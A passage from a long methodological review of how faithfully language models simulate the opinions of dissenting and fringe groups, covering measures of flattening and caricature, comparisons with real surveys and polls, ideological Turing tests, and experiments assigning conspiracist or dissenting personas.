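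If a classifier learned to recognise members of a fringe forum by a handful of slogans, it would accept caricatures that overuse them. A researcher would also have to check how often real members use those slogans.

Measuring flattening in free text requires comparing many answers to see how much they vary. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson took 100 answers from each group and each model. They counted the words and two-word phrases that appeared in fewer than 5 percent of the other answers. They also turned each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together, and measured the average distance between the embeddings and their total variance. They then sorted the answers into five categories and counted how many categories appeared. The models' answers were less varied than people's for nearly every group and measure, and those of GPT-3.5 and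 GPT-4 tended to cover only three of the five categories.

The researchers tried to make GPT-4's writing more varied by raising its temperature, a setting that controls how random its choice of words is. At 1.4, it began to write nonsense. It used more unusual phrases than people did but still fell short on the other three measures, so counting phrases alone would have wrongly suggested that the higher temperature had fixed the flattening.

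None of these four measures directly detects sanitizing. Two posts about a vaccine mandate, one furious and one courteous, may have similar embeddings because they share a subject. Checking tone requires a separate score for hostility or swearing, applied to both simulated and real posts.

### Scoring caricature

CoMPosT, a method Cheng and colleagues published in 2023, was one of the first attempts to measure caricature. The name stands for context, model, persona and topic, the four things that define a simulation. To score a simulation of, say, a nonbinary person posting about computers, the researchers have the same model write three sets of 100 texts. The target set has both the persona and the topic. The topic set is about computers but comes from an unspecified "person". The persona set comes from a nonbinary person, with no topic given.

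The individuation score measures how well a classifier can tell the target texts from those by the unspecified person. The classifier trains on the embeddings of 80 percent of the texts from both sets, then sorts the remaining 20 percent. The score is its accuracy, so 0.5 means the persona makes no detectable difference.

The exaggeration score measures whether the persona has crowded out the topic. The method picks out the words that are significantly commoner in the persona set than in the topic set, and the reverse. The average embeddings of these two groups of words form the ends of an axis, which runs from the topic to the persona. The method then computes how closely each set of texts aligns with the axis (its average cosine similarity, $c$) and rescales the result:

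$$\text{exaggeration} = \frac{c_{\text{target}} - c_{\text{topic}}}{c_{\text{persona}} - c_{\text{topic}}}$$

A score of 0 means the target texts read like anyone's remarks about computers, and a score of 1 means they read like the persona talking about itself. For example, if the similarities were 0.1 for the topic set, 0.5 for the persona set and 0.3 for the target, the score would be 0.5.

Cheng and colleagues had GPT-4 simulate 15 personas in forum comments and interviews. The classifier distinguished every persona from the unspecified person more often than chance. In interviews its accuracy was above 0.95 for every persona, so only the exaggeration score could rank them. In forum comments, exaggeration was highest for nonbinary, Black, Hispanic, Middle Eastern and conservative personas, and lowest for men and women. Broad topics such as health produced more caricature than narrow ones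 such as overcoming a fear of driving, so they recommend using specific topics. They tested no fringe personas.

CoMPosT compares the model only with itself, so its scores can't show whether real members of a group bring up their cause as often as the simulated ones do. A persona so sanitized that it sounded like everyone else would score low and appear free of caricature. The scores can also miss stereotypes. GPT-4's simulated women had low caricature scores even though they praised vacuum cleaners and the other personas didn't. Cheng and colleagues therefore describe a lack of caricature as necessary but not sufficient for a good simulation.

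Later researchers have reused the method and built on the idea behind it. Kuroki, Tian and colleagues (2025) made CoMPosT one of ten benchmark tasks in *Shachi*, a framework for simulations with many agents, and reproduced the published CoMPosT scores with an average error of 0.06, against 0.23 for a baseline. Other researchers can therefore repeat the calculation, but that doesn't make it a better measure of fidelity.

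Michailidis, Törnberg and Santos (2026), in *From Caricature to Collective Artifact*, added the human comparison that CoMPosT lacks. They turned respondents to a large American election survey into personas, describing each person's party, past vote, and the people and institutions they loved and hated. The personas then rated both parties from 0 to 100. The gap between their ratings of their own party and the other was 15 points wider than in the respondents' own answers. Deleting the lists of loves and hates brought the gap into line with the survey. But the personas still credited their own party with every virtue on a list and the other party with every vice, and this changed only when the researchers also deleted the mention of the person's party.

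After Michailidis and colleagues also deleted the past vote from the personas, 46.0 percent of Democratic personas and 22.4 percent of Republican ones said they would follow someone from the other party. An earlier study of Twitter users found that 33 percent of liberals and 20 percent of conservatives did so. But by then the gap in party ratings among the personas had fallen below the gap in the survey. No version of the personas matched every benchmark, and a researcher who checked only one benchmark could have declared success at several different points. They therefore recommend publishing the exact text of the personas, deleting parts of it to see what changes, and comparing the results with several real findings.

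One suggested explanation for the exaggeration is that a survey records a respondent's position on every question but not how much they care about it. When these positions are put in a prompt, the model treats each one as an instruction to follow throughout. Personas for fringe groups are probably more prone to this exaggeration, since the fringe conviction is usually what the researcher has added to the profile.

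### Finding the truth to compare with

Comparing a simulation with real people requires an accurate record of what those people think. Fringe communities often lack one, partly because few members are available to survey. If the community of 100 were instead very large, with the same 60/25/15 split, and a pollster surveyed ten members at random, their answers would differ from the true split by an average total variation distance of about 0.16 through chance alone. A perfect simulation would therefore appear to be wrong by that much. With 300 respondents the figure falls to about 0.03, which helps explain why *SimBench* excluded smaller groups.

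Members may also refuse to take part or give answers milder than their real views, especially if they distrust the institution asking or fear being identified. The recorded answers are then sanitized, and a sanitized simulation will match them well.

Some respondents to opt-in online polls, which anyone can join for a small reward, click through without reading or say yes to everything in the hope of qualifying for more surveys. For the Pew Research Center study *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, Mercer (2026) asked 11,114 American adults four trap questions. Ten percent said they had visited the International Space Station, 8 percent said they had served on a type of icebreaker of which only two were ever built, and 6 percent said they used a social network that doesn't exist. Eighteen percent answered yes to at least one of the four questions. Mercer warns that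 such respondents cause the largest errors in estimates of rare attitudes and behaviours.

In the same survey, 7 percent of respondents said yes to at least ten of 15 yes-or-no questions, many of which should rarely apply. Suppose these respondents would agree with any fringe belief, and 2 percent of the rest really hold the one being polled. The poll would then report almost 9 percent, and about four in five of the apparent believers would be bogus. A simulation that correctly put the belief at 2 percent would look seven points too low, while one that wrongly put it at 8 percent would look accurate.

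Screening helps, but it can also remove the wrong people. Dropping everyone who failed a trap question cut the share of habitual yes-sayers from 7 percent to 1 percent. Matching respondents to voter records by name and address raised it to 12 percent. About half the sample had declined to give those details, and only 3 percent of them were habitual yes-sayers, compared with 12 percent of those who agreed. So the matching mostly discarded sincere people who wanted privacy or weren't registered to vote. Mercer did not study fringe beliefs, but people who distrust institutions seem more likely to withhold an address.

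Researchers can compare a simulation with a community's own posts instead of survey responses. This avoids the problem of inattentive respondents, but the posts come disproportionately from the members who post most.

### Asking someone to judge

Where reliable data are missing, researchers may ask a judge whether a simulation seems right. The cheapest judge is another language model. In *Do LLMs Understand Personality?* (2026), a Llama model that judged personas directly scored 0.58 on a difficult test of ranking answers by fidelity, where random guessing would score 0.5. It scored 0.73 when it judged only stance and 0.76 when it judged only style. More specific questions help, but a model that misunderstands a fringe group's vocabulary will probably also misjudge imitations of that group.

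Human outsiders are easy to mislead. In *The Impostor is Among Us* (2025), participants had to decide whether personas were written by people or AI. They often took AI personas for human work because they were consistent and lifelike. Some thought a stereotypical persona must come from AI, while others thought it reflected reality. Cheng and colleagues cite psychological research showing that people more readily believe stereotypes about groups they have little contact with. Few people have much contact with a fringe group, so a caricature of one may be especially convincing.

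Specialists know more, but they can see a group differently from its members. In *Understanding Down Syndrome Stereotypes in LLM-Based Personas* (2025), ten people who worked with or cared for people with Down syndrome talked to simulated people with the condition, rated them and picked out stereotyped statements. Nobody with Down syndrome was a judge. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson point out that relatives and carers have sometimes pressed for medical treatment for autism while autistic people wanted accommodation and less stigma. Similarly, a scholar of extremism might recognise a movement's doctrine but not what its members joke about.

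Members of a group can notice details that neither data nor specialists reveal, such as a word nobody in the group uses, an argument everyone gave up years ago, or the absence of a grudge they share. Members act as judges in an Ideological Turing Test, where someone has to argue for a view they reject well enough to convince those who hold it, though so far the test has compared people with people. *The Ideological Turing Test* (Brand, Brady and Stafford, 2025) reports one run in Britain on veganism, Brexit and Covid-19 vaccines. Six hundred people each wrote three arguments for their own side and three that an opponent might give. Another 1,200 people, drawn equally from the two sides of each issue, then rated how far they agreed with the arguments, without knowing who had written them. An argument passed if holders of the view agreed with it at least as much as they did, on average, with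 arguments from their own side.

People who opposed the vaccines rated genuine arguments from their own side an average of 5.57 out of 7. They rated arguments by vaccine supporters posing as opponents 5.00, and 54 percent of those passed. These results are a useful human baseline for a model because they show how well ordinary outsiders can imitate a dissenting group. Such a test also needs genuine arguments for comparison, because a group may rate even its own side's arguments low. Non-vegans rated theirs only 4.49. When vegans posed as non-vegans, 32 percent of their arguments passed a fixed standard of "agree" or better, but 71 percent passed a standard relative to the genuine arguments.

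Before the rating, Brand and colleagues rewrote third-person arguments in the first person and removed sneers. For example, they turned one writer's remark about "idiots" who expect to become magnetic into a plain statement of that belief. These edits were reasonable in a study of whether people understand their opponents' reasons, but a test of a model should keep the original tone, because tone may reveal an imitation. Agreement also differs from recognition, since members may agree with a mild version of their views that none of them would post.

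Members of a group may fail to spot impostors even when they try. Experimental History's *Both Democrats and Republicans can pass the Ideological Turing Test* describes a 2019 experiment in which 902 Americans explained why they were Democrats or Republicans, half of them lying about their party. Another 746 partisans, who could earn a bonus for correct guesses, did no better than chance at telling real members of their own party from pretenders. Yet a statistical model classified about 70 percent of the statements correctly, so an imitation could pass this kind of test while still being measurably wrong.

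That result may not carry over to small groups. Americans hear about both parties constantly, so most can produce a passable imitation of either, but few outsiders could write a convincing post for Stormfront or Incels. Members of such groups might do much better than chance at spotting imitators. The readers also saw only single statements of about a hundred words, and pretending would have been harder if they could have asked questions.

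None of these studies had members of a fringe community judge a model's imitation of them. A study could do this by making a small change to Brand and colleagues' design, adding a model's arguments to those of the pretenders. Brand and colleagues recruited 300 opponents of Covid-19 vaccines, which suggests that at least some such communities will take part. Members would also have to judge whole sets of posts, because flattening doesn't show in a single post.

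## Surveys: simulated answers against real ones

Testing simulated people requires a description of each real person and that person's answers, and a national survey supplies both. When Argyle, Busby and colleagues introduced silicon sampling, they used the American National Election Studies (ANES), a long-running academic survey of American voters. They turned each participant's race, age, gender, ideology and party into a short first-person backstory. GPT-3, a base model, then continued the story with a presidential vote or a list of words describing Democrats and Republicans. Within broad groups, such as members of one race or one party, the simulated answers closely tracked the real ones.

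In 2023, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues compared the opinions language models expressed with those of 60 American demographic groups, on subjects from abortion to automation. The mismatch was about as wide as the gap between Democrats and Republicans on climate change, and telling a model which group to represent did not remove it.

Averages can also hide a loss of variety. *ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man* (Li, Li and Qiu, 2025) builds on an earlier test in which political scientists gave ChatGPT the profiles of 7,530 ANES respondents and asked each persona to rate political and social groups from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). The average ratings looked plausible, but the gap between partisans' ratings of their own party and the other party had a standard deviation of 31 points among real people and 16 among simulated ones. A researcher planning a study from the simulated data would conclude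 that 33 partisans were enough to detect how much the gap had grown since 2012. The estimate from the real data is almost ten times as high. Simulated partisans were also more hostile than real ones, and Black Republicans, who dissent from most Black voters, were among the most exaggerated.

### Good totals from bad subgroups

Verasight, an American survey company, has published a series of tests since August 2025. The first, *Your Polls On ChatGPT* (Morris, 2025), compared simulated answers with those of 1,500 real adults. On approval of President Trump and on which party people wanted to win Congress, the models were off by 4 to 23 points, according to FlowingData's *real polling asks real people unlike synthetic sampling* (2025). Even the best model overstated disapproval of Trump, and it almost never answered "don't know", while about 3 percent of people did.

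Errors were larger for subgroups than for the totals, averaging about 8 points. Disapproval of Trump among Black respondents was off by as much as 15. Verasight's *Synthetic Sampling Report IV* puts the average subgroup error nearer 10 points and reports that errors could reach 30 points in the smallest subgroups.

A simulation can make such errors and still get the total right, because they can cancel out. Suppose a country is split evenly between two parties, and 10 percent of one party and 90 percent of the other support a policy. A simulation that puts these figures at 0 and 100 percent gets the national total right, at 50 percent. A pollster who checked only that total would not notice that the simulation had left out every dissenter in both parties.

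Verasight also tried to fix the errors by using a newer model and giving the models more data from real respondents. *Synthetic Sampling Report II* found that neither reliably helped, and one estimate on immigration missed by 11.3 points. Verasight later tested THESEUS, a system of digital twins, in *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* THESEUS came within 2.1 points of a real poll on approval of Trump and within 1.8 on the vote for Congress, but it missed by as much as 12.8 on newer or less prominent questions.

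Increasing the number of simulated people from 500 to 5,000 reduced the average error of THESEUS only from 6.8 points to 6.7. In a real random poll, ten times as many interviews would cut the sampling error by about two thirds. Extra simulated people help less because they all come from the same model and repeat its errors. Researchers therefore can't make up for a fringe group's rarity by simulating more of its members.

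Simulated respondents rarely or never choose some answers that real people give. For questions that let people choose several options, Verasight's *Can Large Language Models Replicate Survey Data Across Topics?* marks those that more than 5 percent of people chose but fewer than 1 percent of simulated respondents did. A missing option may be the most important one to someone who wants to know what a minority thinks.

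Elections are a harder test than other surveys because the true result eventually comes out. Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* reports that in 14 Senate races in 2026, synthetic data missed the margin between the two parties by 8.3 points, while polling averages from the same day missed it by 6.4. Both figures are root-mean-square errors, averages that give large misses extra weight. Fourteen races are too few to settle how large the difference is, and the real polls were not very precise either.

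Verasight sells human surveys, so it has a commercial interest in reporting that simulated ones fail. Pew Research Center, which does not sell its polls, reached a similar conclusion in an experiment published in September 2026, which tested whether AI-generated answers could reproduce the results of its high-quality polls. *Silicon Samples and Synthetic Surveys* (Smith et al., 2026) concludes that surveys of digital twins estimate the public mood poorly and are especially error-prone for some subgroups, including Republicans and Black adults.

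*AI survey samples poorly replicate human public opinion* (Smith, 2026) reports that Pew's twins also gave some answers nearly unanimously. This may be the most damaging error for a dissenting group. If 88 percent of real people hold a view and 99 percent of simulated people do, the simulation has reduced the share of dissenters from 12 percent to 1 percent.

Digital twins draw on far more information than a short demographic profile, but they track individuals weakly. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) compared twins with the people they copied across 19 pre-registered studies and 164 outcomes. The average correlation was 0.20, so a twin's answer accounts for about 4 percent of the variation in real answers. The twins described earlier matched 72 percent of individual answers, but a twin can get many matches by giving common answers. Correlation is more relevant for finding the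 member of a group who disagrees with the rest, because it is high only when twins capture how people differ from one another.

### Exaggerated and shrunken differences

Errors in simulated subgroup answers run in different directions across tests. Pew found that synthetic respondents exaggerate the differences between demographic groups, but THESEUS pulled the answers of every party group towards an even split. Its answers were off by 13.8 points for Democrats, 11.7 for Republicans and 10.4 for independents.

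Ratto (2026), in *When LLMs Speak for Groups*, tested three leading models against ten surveys of Americans and Canadians on seven subjects, from health to crime, with groups defined by sex, age, education, race or ethnicity, income and employment. The models compressed group differences on some subjects and exaggerated them on others. They tended to exaggerate differences by education, sex and race, and to erase differences in lived experience, such as access to services. They rarely matched the surveys on which groups differed most. Different models sometimes misrepresented the same group in opposite ways on the same question, so no single correction would work for all of them.

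Ratto also tried giving every group the survey's average answer, and this crude method was more accurate than the models. This is a poor result, because a model can misjudge the size of the differences between groups and still beat the average. Suppose 45 percent of one group and 55 percent of another support a policy. The average, 50, is off by 5 points for each group. A model that shrinks the difference, to 48 and 52, is off by only 3, and one that doubles it, to 40 and 60, is off by 5. To do worse than the average, a model has to more than double the difference, reverse it, or get the overall level wrong. The alignment-trained models that Grief-Albert and colleagues tested roughly doubled the differences between groups, so in this example their personas would be about as accurate as the average.

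Ratto's models were less accurate for people with less education, lower incomes or no work, and for racial and ethnic minorities. None of these is a fringe community. If his comparison with the national average were repeated for flat-earthers, a model given a flat-earther persona would easily be more accurate than the average on the shape of the earth, but the average might well be more accurate on rent or football. Researchers could run this test on any fringe group whose members have answered ordinary survey questions, and it would show whether naming the group's conviction distorts the model's other answers.

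Small changes to a prompt can matter as much as the choice of model. Political scientists working with American data have found that changing only the order of the facts a model is given about each respondent can shift topline estimates by ten points or more. They also found that accuracy drops substantially for uncommon combinations such as Black Republicans. This drop weakens the popular argument that simulation will be most useful for people whom pollsters struggle to reach.

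### How minority answers disappear

Li and colleagues studied what happens to disagreement inside small groups. They borrow the term "Das Man" from the philosopher Martin Heidegger, who used it for the anonymous "they" in "what they say", and argue that a chatbot gives this common opinion even when it plays an individual. They had GPT-4 and three sizes of Llama 3.1 play 395 personas, each a combination of sex, race, education and religion found in the 2020 ANES, and answer one question about abortion and one about unauthorised immigrants. They recorded the probability that the model gave each option, so they didn't have to run each persona hundreds of times.

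They scored the models by the chance that a simulated answer matches the answer of a randomly chosen real member of the same group. This is the individual match from the hypothetical community of 100, where the simulation that gave everyone the majority answer scored higher than the one that kept both minorities. They also counted the groups in which more than 95 percent gave the same answer. In the table, the match scores weight each group by its size, and the other columns weight all groups equally.

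| Answers from | Match, abortion | Near-unanimous groups, abortion | Match, immigration | Near-unanimous groups, immigration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy of the survey | 0.44 | 40% | 0.45 | 30% |
| Always the group's commonest answer | 0.56 | 100% | 0.59 | 100% |
| GPT-4 | 0.49 | 80% | 0.55 | nearly 100% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.47 | 80% | 0.55 | nearly 100% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.48 | 40% | 0.55 | nearly 100% |
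| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.44 | 30% | 0.55 | fewer than the others |

On immigration, all four models scored higher than an exact copy of the survey, and the three largest did so while giving almost every group the same answer. The score of 0.55 suggests this answer was that unauthorised immigrants should be allowed to stay and eventually become citizens if they meet certain requirements. In the survey, 55 percent of respondents chose that option, so a model that gave it to everyone would score about 0.55. The other respondents chose deporting all unauthorised immigrants as felons (12 percent), a temporary guest worker scheme (15 percent) or citizenship without penalties (17 percent), and these three views seem to have nearly disappeared from the simulated sample.

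The survey's small groups make the models look better than they should. The ANES sample of 6,475 people has only about 16 for each of the 395 groups. In a group that small, a single dissenter is usually enough to push the majority below 95 percent, but a group with only one or two respondents may be unanimous by chance. Some of the 40 percent of groups that agreed about abortion probably did so only because the survey reached so few of their members. The real population is therefore more divided than the table suggests, and Llama 70B's apparent match with the survey on abortion isn't reassuring. Li and colleagues note that the model's answers are less varied overall.

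The smallest Llama kept more variety than the larger ones on both questions. It was also slightly less accurate on abortion, and Li and colleagues read this as a sign that accuracy and variety trade off. They propose that models understate the variety within groups because training rewards matching individuals, and always giving the majority view matches the most people.

But, as *SimBench* argues, base models receive a different reward. Training on text scores a model by the logarithm of the probability it gave to what someone actually wrote. Suppose 80 percent of a group hold one view and 20 percent another, and a model gives the majority view with probability $q$. Its average score is

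$$0.8\ln q + 0.2\ln(1-q)$$

which is highest at $q = 0.8$, the true share. The proposed explanation therefore fits later training better, when raters or example answers may reward the expected reply, and all four models had been through such training. Li and colleagues also raise the possibility that developers' safety rules filter out some views that minorities really hold, though they did not test this.

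Li and colleagues read off the models' probabilities, the method on which tuned models did so badly in *SimBench*. It is a harsh test, but close to what happens in silicon sampling. A model might correctly estimate that 12 percent of people want mass deportation and still never simulate one of them.

### Whether the parts add up

In a real survey, the answers of men and women always combine to give the answers of everyone. Simulated answers don't necessarily do so, because the model produces each group's answers separately. Li and colleagues tested this by giving the models no persona, then only a sex, then adding race, education and religion one at a time. They recombined the narrow groups in their real proportions and compared the results.

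On abortion, the models' answers for narrow groups did not match their answers for the broader groups containing them. When the persona had up to three traits, GPT-4 and the largest Llama mostly answered that a woman should always be able to choose, as did half of the real respondents. Once the persona included a religion, the most common answer was that the law should allow abortion only after rape or incest or to save the woman's life. Only 23 percent of real respondents chose that. About a third of the sample had no particular religion, or were agnostic or atheist, so the models must have assigned the restrictive view to most believers. They appear to have assumed that a person's religion determines their view on abortion. The real survey included many Catholics who support abortion rights, but a pollster relying on the simulation would have little reason to suspect they exist.

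Li and colleagues suggest that researchers could use this inconsistency. They could ask a model what many narrower groups of men think, rather than what men in general think, and combine the answers to get a more varied result. Li and colleagues call this synthetic variation. However, the abortion answers show that some of the added variety may come from replacing one stereotype with another. Personas with four traits produced more disagreement about abortion than the single trait "male" did, but their combined answers gave the wrong national majority.

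Consistency is a particularly useful test for fringe communities because it doesn't need real respondents. Suppose a model estimates that 2 percent would accept a measles vaccine when it simulates religious vaccine refusers, and 5 percent when it simulates non-religious ones. The figure for all refusers must then lie between 2 and 5 percent, whatever the mix of the two groups. If the model's estimate for vaccine refusers in general is 20 percent, at least one of the three estimates is wrong. Passing the test proves much less, because a model that gives every group the same answer is perfectly consistent. This is why the immigration results looked more consistent than the abortion results.

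### Outside the United States

Models are trained on far more text about American politics than about most other countries' politics, so American surveys are probably an easy test. There is less evidence from other countries. Ratto's surveys included Canada, but his main findings combine the Canadian and American results.

In Germany, von der Heyde, Haensch and Wenz gave GPT-3.5 the profiles of 1,905 respondents to a survey on the 2017 federal election and asked it, in German, how each had voted. The profiles were unusually detailed, with 13 facts about each person, including income, ideology, preferred party and views on immigration and inequality. Li and colleagues report that the predictions were better than chance, but that is a low standard when the profiles already include the party each person identifies with. The predictions leaned towards the Greens and the Left. GPT-3.5 is several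 generations old, and newer models may be less biased.

A Chilean comparison found that models could match answers to questions about trust with more than 90 percent accuracy, but results on other questions varied widely. Accuracy that high is little evidence of how well models simulate dissenters unless the question divided people. If nine in ten respondents give the same answer, a model can score 90 percent by giving that answer for everyone, leaving out the remaining tenth.

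### The case for simulated samples

Simulated toplines on familiar partisan questions are often close to the truth, including the THESEUS estimates of Trump's approval and the vote for Congress. A model can produce them in minutes, and they may be enough for a client who only wants a rough national figure. But pollsters ask these questions constantly and newspapers report the results, so a model may do well on them because the polls were in its training data. That would also explain the larger errors on less prominent questions. Few polls question members of fringe communities, so a model has little polling data on them to draw on.

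Human surveys also disagree with one another, and a fair test should allow for that. A study led by the London School of Economics gave the same survey to 7,755 people in seven samples and compared their answers with those from an AI platform. Two samples came from opt-in panels, one from the paid-task website Prolific, two from firms that pool respondents from several sources, and two from recruitment through Facebook and Instagram. The synthetic results could fall within the range of the human ones, according to Research Live's *Synthetic surveys comparable to traditional research, finds study*. Electric Twin, a company that sells synthetic data, supported the research.

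Falling within the range of results from seven recruiting methods is a reasonable standard for a market researcher choosing between cheap sources, but a weak one for fidelity, because the methods can differ a lot and the worst of them sets the edge of the range. Opt-in samples also include people who will say yes to almost anything, so matching those samples on a rare belief would be a poor sign.

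A better argument for simulation is that researchers don't have to choose. In a hybrid design they interview some real people and use simulated answers to sharpen the estimate. Broska, Howes and van Loon proposed one in 2024 under the name of mixed subjects design. In a simple version, the researcher interviews $n$ people, simulates the same $n$ people, and also simulates a much larger number, $N$, from the same population. The estimate is

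$$\hat{p} = \bar{y}_n + \lambda\,(\bar{s}_N - \bar{s}_n)$$

where $\bar{y}_n$ is the average real answer, $\bar{s}_n$ the average simulated answer for the same people, $\bar{s}_N$ the average for the large simulated group, and $\lambda$ sets how much the simulation counts.

A model's bias appears in both simulated averages and so cancels out. Suppose a sanitized simulation puts a belief at 2 percent where the interviews put it at 12 percent, and at 2.5 percent in the larger simulated group. With $\lambda$ at 1, the estimate is 12 + (2.5 − 2), or 12.5 percent. Despite its 10-point error, the model changes the estimate only by the half-point difference between its two samples.

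The gain depends on the correlation, $r$, between real and simulated answers. With the best choice of $\lambda$ and a very large $N$, the variance of the estimate is multiplied by $1 - r^2$. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* found an average correlation of 0.20, which makes this factor 0.96, so 1,000 interviews give the precision of about 1,040. At a correlation of 0.7, they would give the precision of nearly 2,000. A hybrid design is therefore safe but, with current twins, saves few interviews. It also needs real members of the group being studied, because if the $n$ people include three members of a sect, the correction for that sect is estimated from only those three.

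### Too few fringe respondents

Almost all of this evidence concerns people who disagree with most others of their own race, religion or party. The views closest to the fringe in the ANES questions are that abortion should never be permitted, held by 10 percent of adults, and that all unauthorised immigrants should be deported as felons, held by 12 percent. Views this common are dissenting rather than fringe, so the findings about how models erase them apply directly to dissenting communities. The findings also give reason to expect similar or worse losses for fringe communities, but no survey described here measured those losses.

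Standard surveys can't easily show how faithfully models simulate small religious communities. Of the 6,475 people in the sample that Li and colleagues used, 46 were Muslim and 40 were Hindu. The researchers excluded people who gave their religion as "something else" because they thought the category would give a model too little information. Members of a sect that has set a date for the end of the world would probably have chosen that answer.

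If a community makes up one in a thousand adults, a pollster would have to interview about 300,000 adults at random to find the 300 members that *SimBench* required. Recruiting through the community's own forums or meetings would cost far less, but the members who distrust researchers most would be the most likely to stay out of the sample.

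## Experiments that assign a fringe belief or an unsympathetic character

Few surveys reach sects and similar groups, so researchers have written beliefs and characters into prompts and had models answer as conspiracists, partisans who break with their own side, villains and zealots. Researchers who have had no contact with such people usually have none of their answers to compare with the model's. Most of these experiments therefore show how far a model will follow an assigned role, and only a few can show whether its answers match those of real people.

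### Supplying conspiracist beliefs

In *Do Androids Dream of Unseen Puppeteers?*, Corso, Pierri and De Francisci Morales (2025) tested four open-weight models, including a copy of Gemma 3 that lacks the usual safeguards, on 126 statements from psychological questionnaires. The questionnaires measure a general readiness to suspect hidden plots, called a conspiracy mindset, rather than belief in any one theory. The statements fall into five themes: nothing happens by coincidence, secret groups hold power, scientists can't be trusted, someone hides the truth from the public, and aliens have visited. The models predicted a survey answer to each statement, from 1 (strong disagreement) to 5 (strong agreement).

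When the prompt described nobody in particular, the models averaged 3.8 on hidden truth, 3.4 on coincidences and 2.2 on aliens, with the other two themes neutral or lower. The Gemma model without safeguards agreed more than the ordinary models, and Qwen3 agreed least. Many people also agree with statements about hidden truth, so a score of 3.8 does not by itself show a leaning towards conspiracy theories. Corso and colleagues compared the models' answers to five such statements with human answers that Martin Bruder and colleagues published in 2013, converted to the same scale.

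| Statement, paraphrased | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| The public never hears about many very important events | 4.10 | 3.9 |
| Politicians usually hide their true motives | 4.05 | 3.9 |
| Secret organisations greatly influence politics | 3.62 | 3.0 |
| Government agencies closely monitor every citizen | 2.56 | 3.0 |
| Events that seem unconnected often result from secret activities | 2.88 | 3.8 |

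On single statements, the models score up to 0.9 points higher than people and up to 0.6 lower, although the averages over the five statements are close, at 3.52 for models and 3.44 for people. The models' figures are identical for both statements in a theme, which suggests that they are averages for the whole theme and not answers to the individual statements. Corso and colleagues call the comparison descriptive, and it covers only the condition without a persona.

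They next added demographic profiles of 160 people from an earlier study, five for every combination of age, sex, race, wealth and party, with each trait split into two groups. The profiles moved the scores towards 3, the neutral answer. The shift was largest for statements the models had disagreed with, so the models rejected those less strongly. Scores were higher for people who were non-white, older, poorer or Republican. Most of these differences are partly in line with field studies, but the age difference isn't, because those studies link conspiracy beliefs to younger people or find no effect of age. When the models explained their scores, they mentioned distrust more for Republicans and critical thinking more for Democrats.

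The shift towards 3 could be an improvement or an error. Developers train assistants to reject wild claims, so a model with no persona is less credulous than real people, and the shift may correct for that. But a model that answered "neither agree nor disagree" for everyone would also average 3, however divided the real group was. To tell which explanation is right, Corso and colleagues would have needed answers to the conspiracy questions from real people who fit the profiles, and they had none.

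In the condition closest to simulating a fringe community, the prompt listed the persona's beliefs, which were statements from one of the themes. The models then rated their agreement with statements from all the themes. To test the theme used in the prompt, the researchers put 80 percent of its statements in the prompt and tested the models on the rest. Average agreement rose above 4.5 in all five themes. On a five-point scale, that is possible only if more than half of the answers were "strong agreement". Answers to a control set of oddball questions barely moved, so the models weren't just agreeing with everything. They also didn't refuse, which Corso and colleagues contrast with the refusals that openly racist requests tend to meet. Refusals may therefore be less of an obstacle to simulating conspiracists than to simulating white nationalists.

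Real believers may not answer this way. People who hold one conspiracy belief do tend to hold others, which is why psychologists speak of a mindset, but that tendency is much weaker than strong agreement with all of them. On the invented forum of parents who refuse vaccines, the nurse who distrusts the health service finds the man with theories about the ministry embarrassing. A model given her doubts about medicine as a list of beliefs would probably caricature her by having her agree with him, and might give her a belief in aliens as well.

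Only one result in this condition can be compared with a known human pattern, and it doesn't match. People who believe conspiracy theories tend to score lower on a questionnaire about actively open-minded thinking, the willingness to weigh evidence against one's own view. The models scored slightly higher when assigned conspiracist beliefs. Corso and colleagues suggest that the models may associate alternative explanations with an open mind. Researchers could run a better test on existing questionnaire data by taking the people who strongly agreed with one theme and comparing their answers on the other themes with the model's.

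Corso and colleagues also combined the two kinds of prompt, giving the models both conspiracist beliefs and a demographic profile. Even with the beliefs stated outright, the profile again moved the answers towards neutral, though less than before.

### The dissenter within a group

A person's stated view and group label conflict most when the person disagrees with their own side. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Biases in Persona-Steered Generation*, Liu, Diab and Fried (2024) use the term "incongruous persona" for someone with a view that their group makes less likely, such as a liberal who wants higher military spending. In Pew survey data, 44.5 percent of self-described American liberals and conservatives held at least one of the ten beliefs most typical of the other side.

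Liu and colleagues paired each of sixty stances from Pew surveys on politics, race and gender with a group: liberal or conservative, Black or white, male or female. Seven models, including GPT-3.5 and several built on Llama 2, wrote statements that a member of that group who held the stance would agree with. GPT-4 judged whether each statement supported the assigned stance or the opposite one, and on a sample of 1,200 statements it agreed closely with paid human raters. The table gives the percentage of statements that supported the assigned stance.

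| Subject of the stance | No group named | Stance typical of the group | Stance at odds with the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 91.6 | 92.5 | 75.9 |
| Race | 89.3 | 89.1 | 81.2 |
| Gender | 83.8 | 82.8 | 78.1 |

The average gap between typical and dissenting personas is 9.7 points. For politics it is 16.6, and about one in four statements by political dissenters took the side that the model had been instructed to oppose. Naming the group barely helped when the stance was typical of it. A researcher who wants only the dissenting view would do better to leave the group out of the prompt, but would lose any other information about the person that the label provides.

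GPT-3.5 came closest to solving the problem. Its dissenters on race and gender kept their assigned stance about 98 percent of the time, although on politics the rate fell from 100 percent to 83.5 percent. But its statements were also by far the most alike, scoring 0.186 on a measure of variation in meaning, against more than 0.5 for two models trained only on example replies. The models were thus likely either to abandon the dissenting stance or to produce dissenters who sounded very similar. The dissenting personas scored lower than typical ones on an exaggeration measure adapted from CoMPosT (0.114 against 0.146), probably because someone with a rare view for her group is less likely to use the group's stock phrases.

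Liu and colleagues found that the side a model picked in a multiple-choice survey matched the side it would argue more reliably in free text 51.5 percent of the time, barely above chance. This is a reason not to treat high agreement scores like those of the simulated conspiracists as evidence that the same models could write a convincing conspiracist post.

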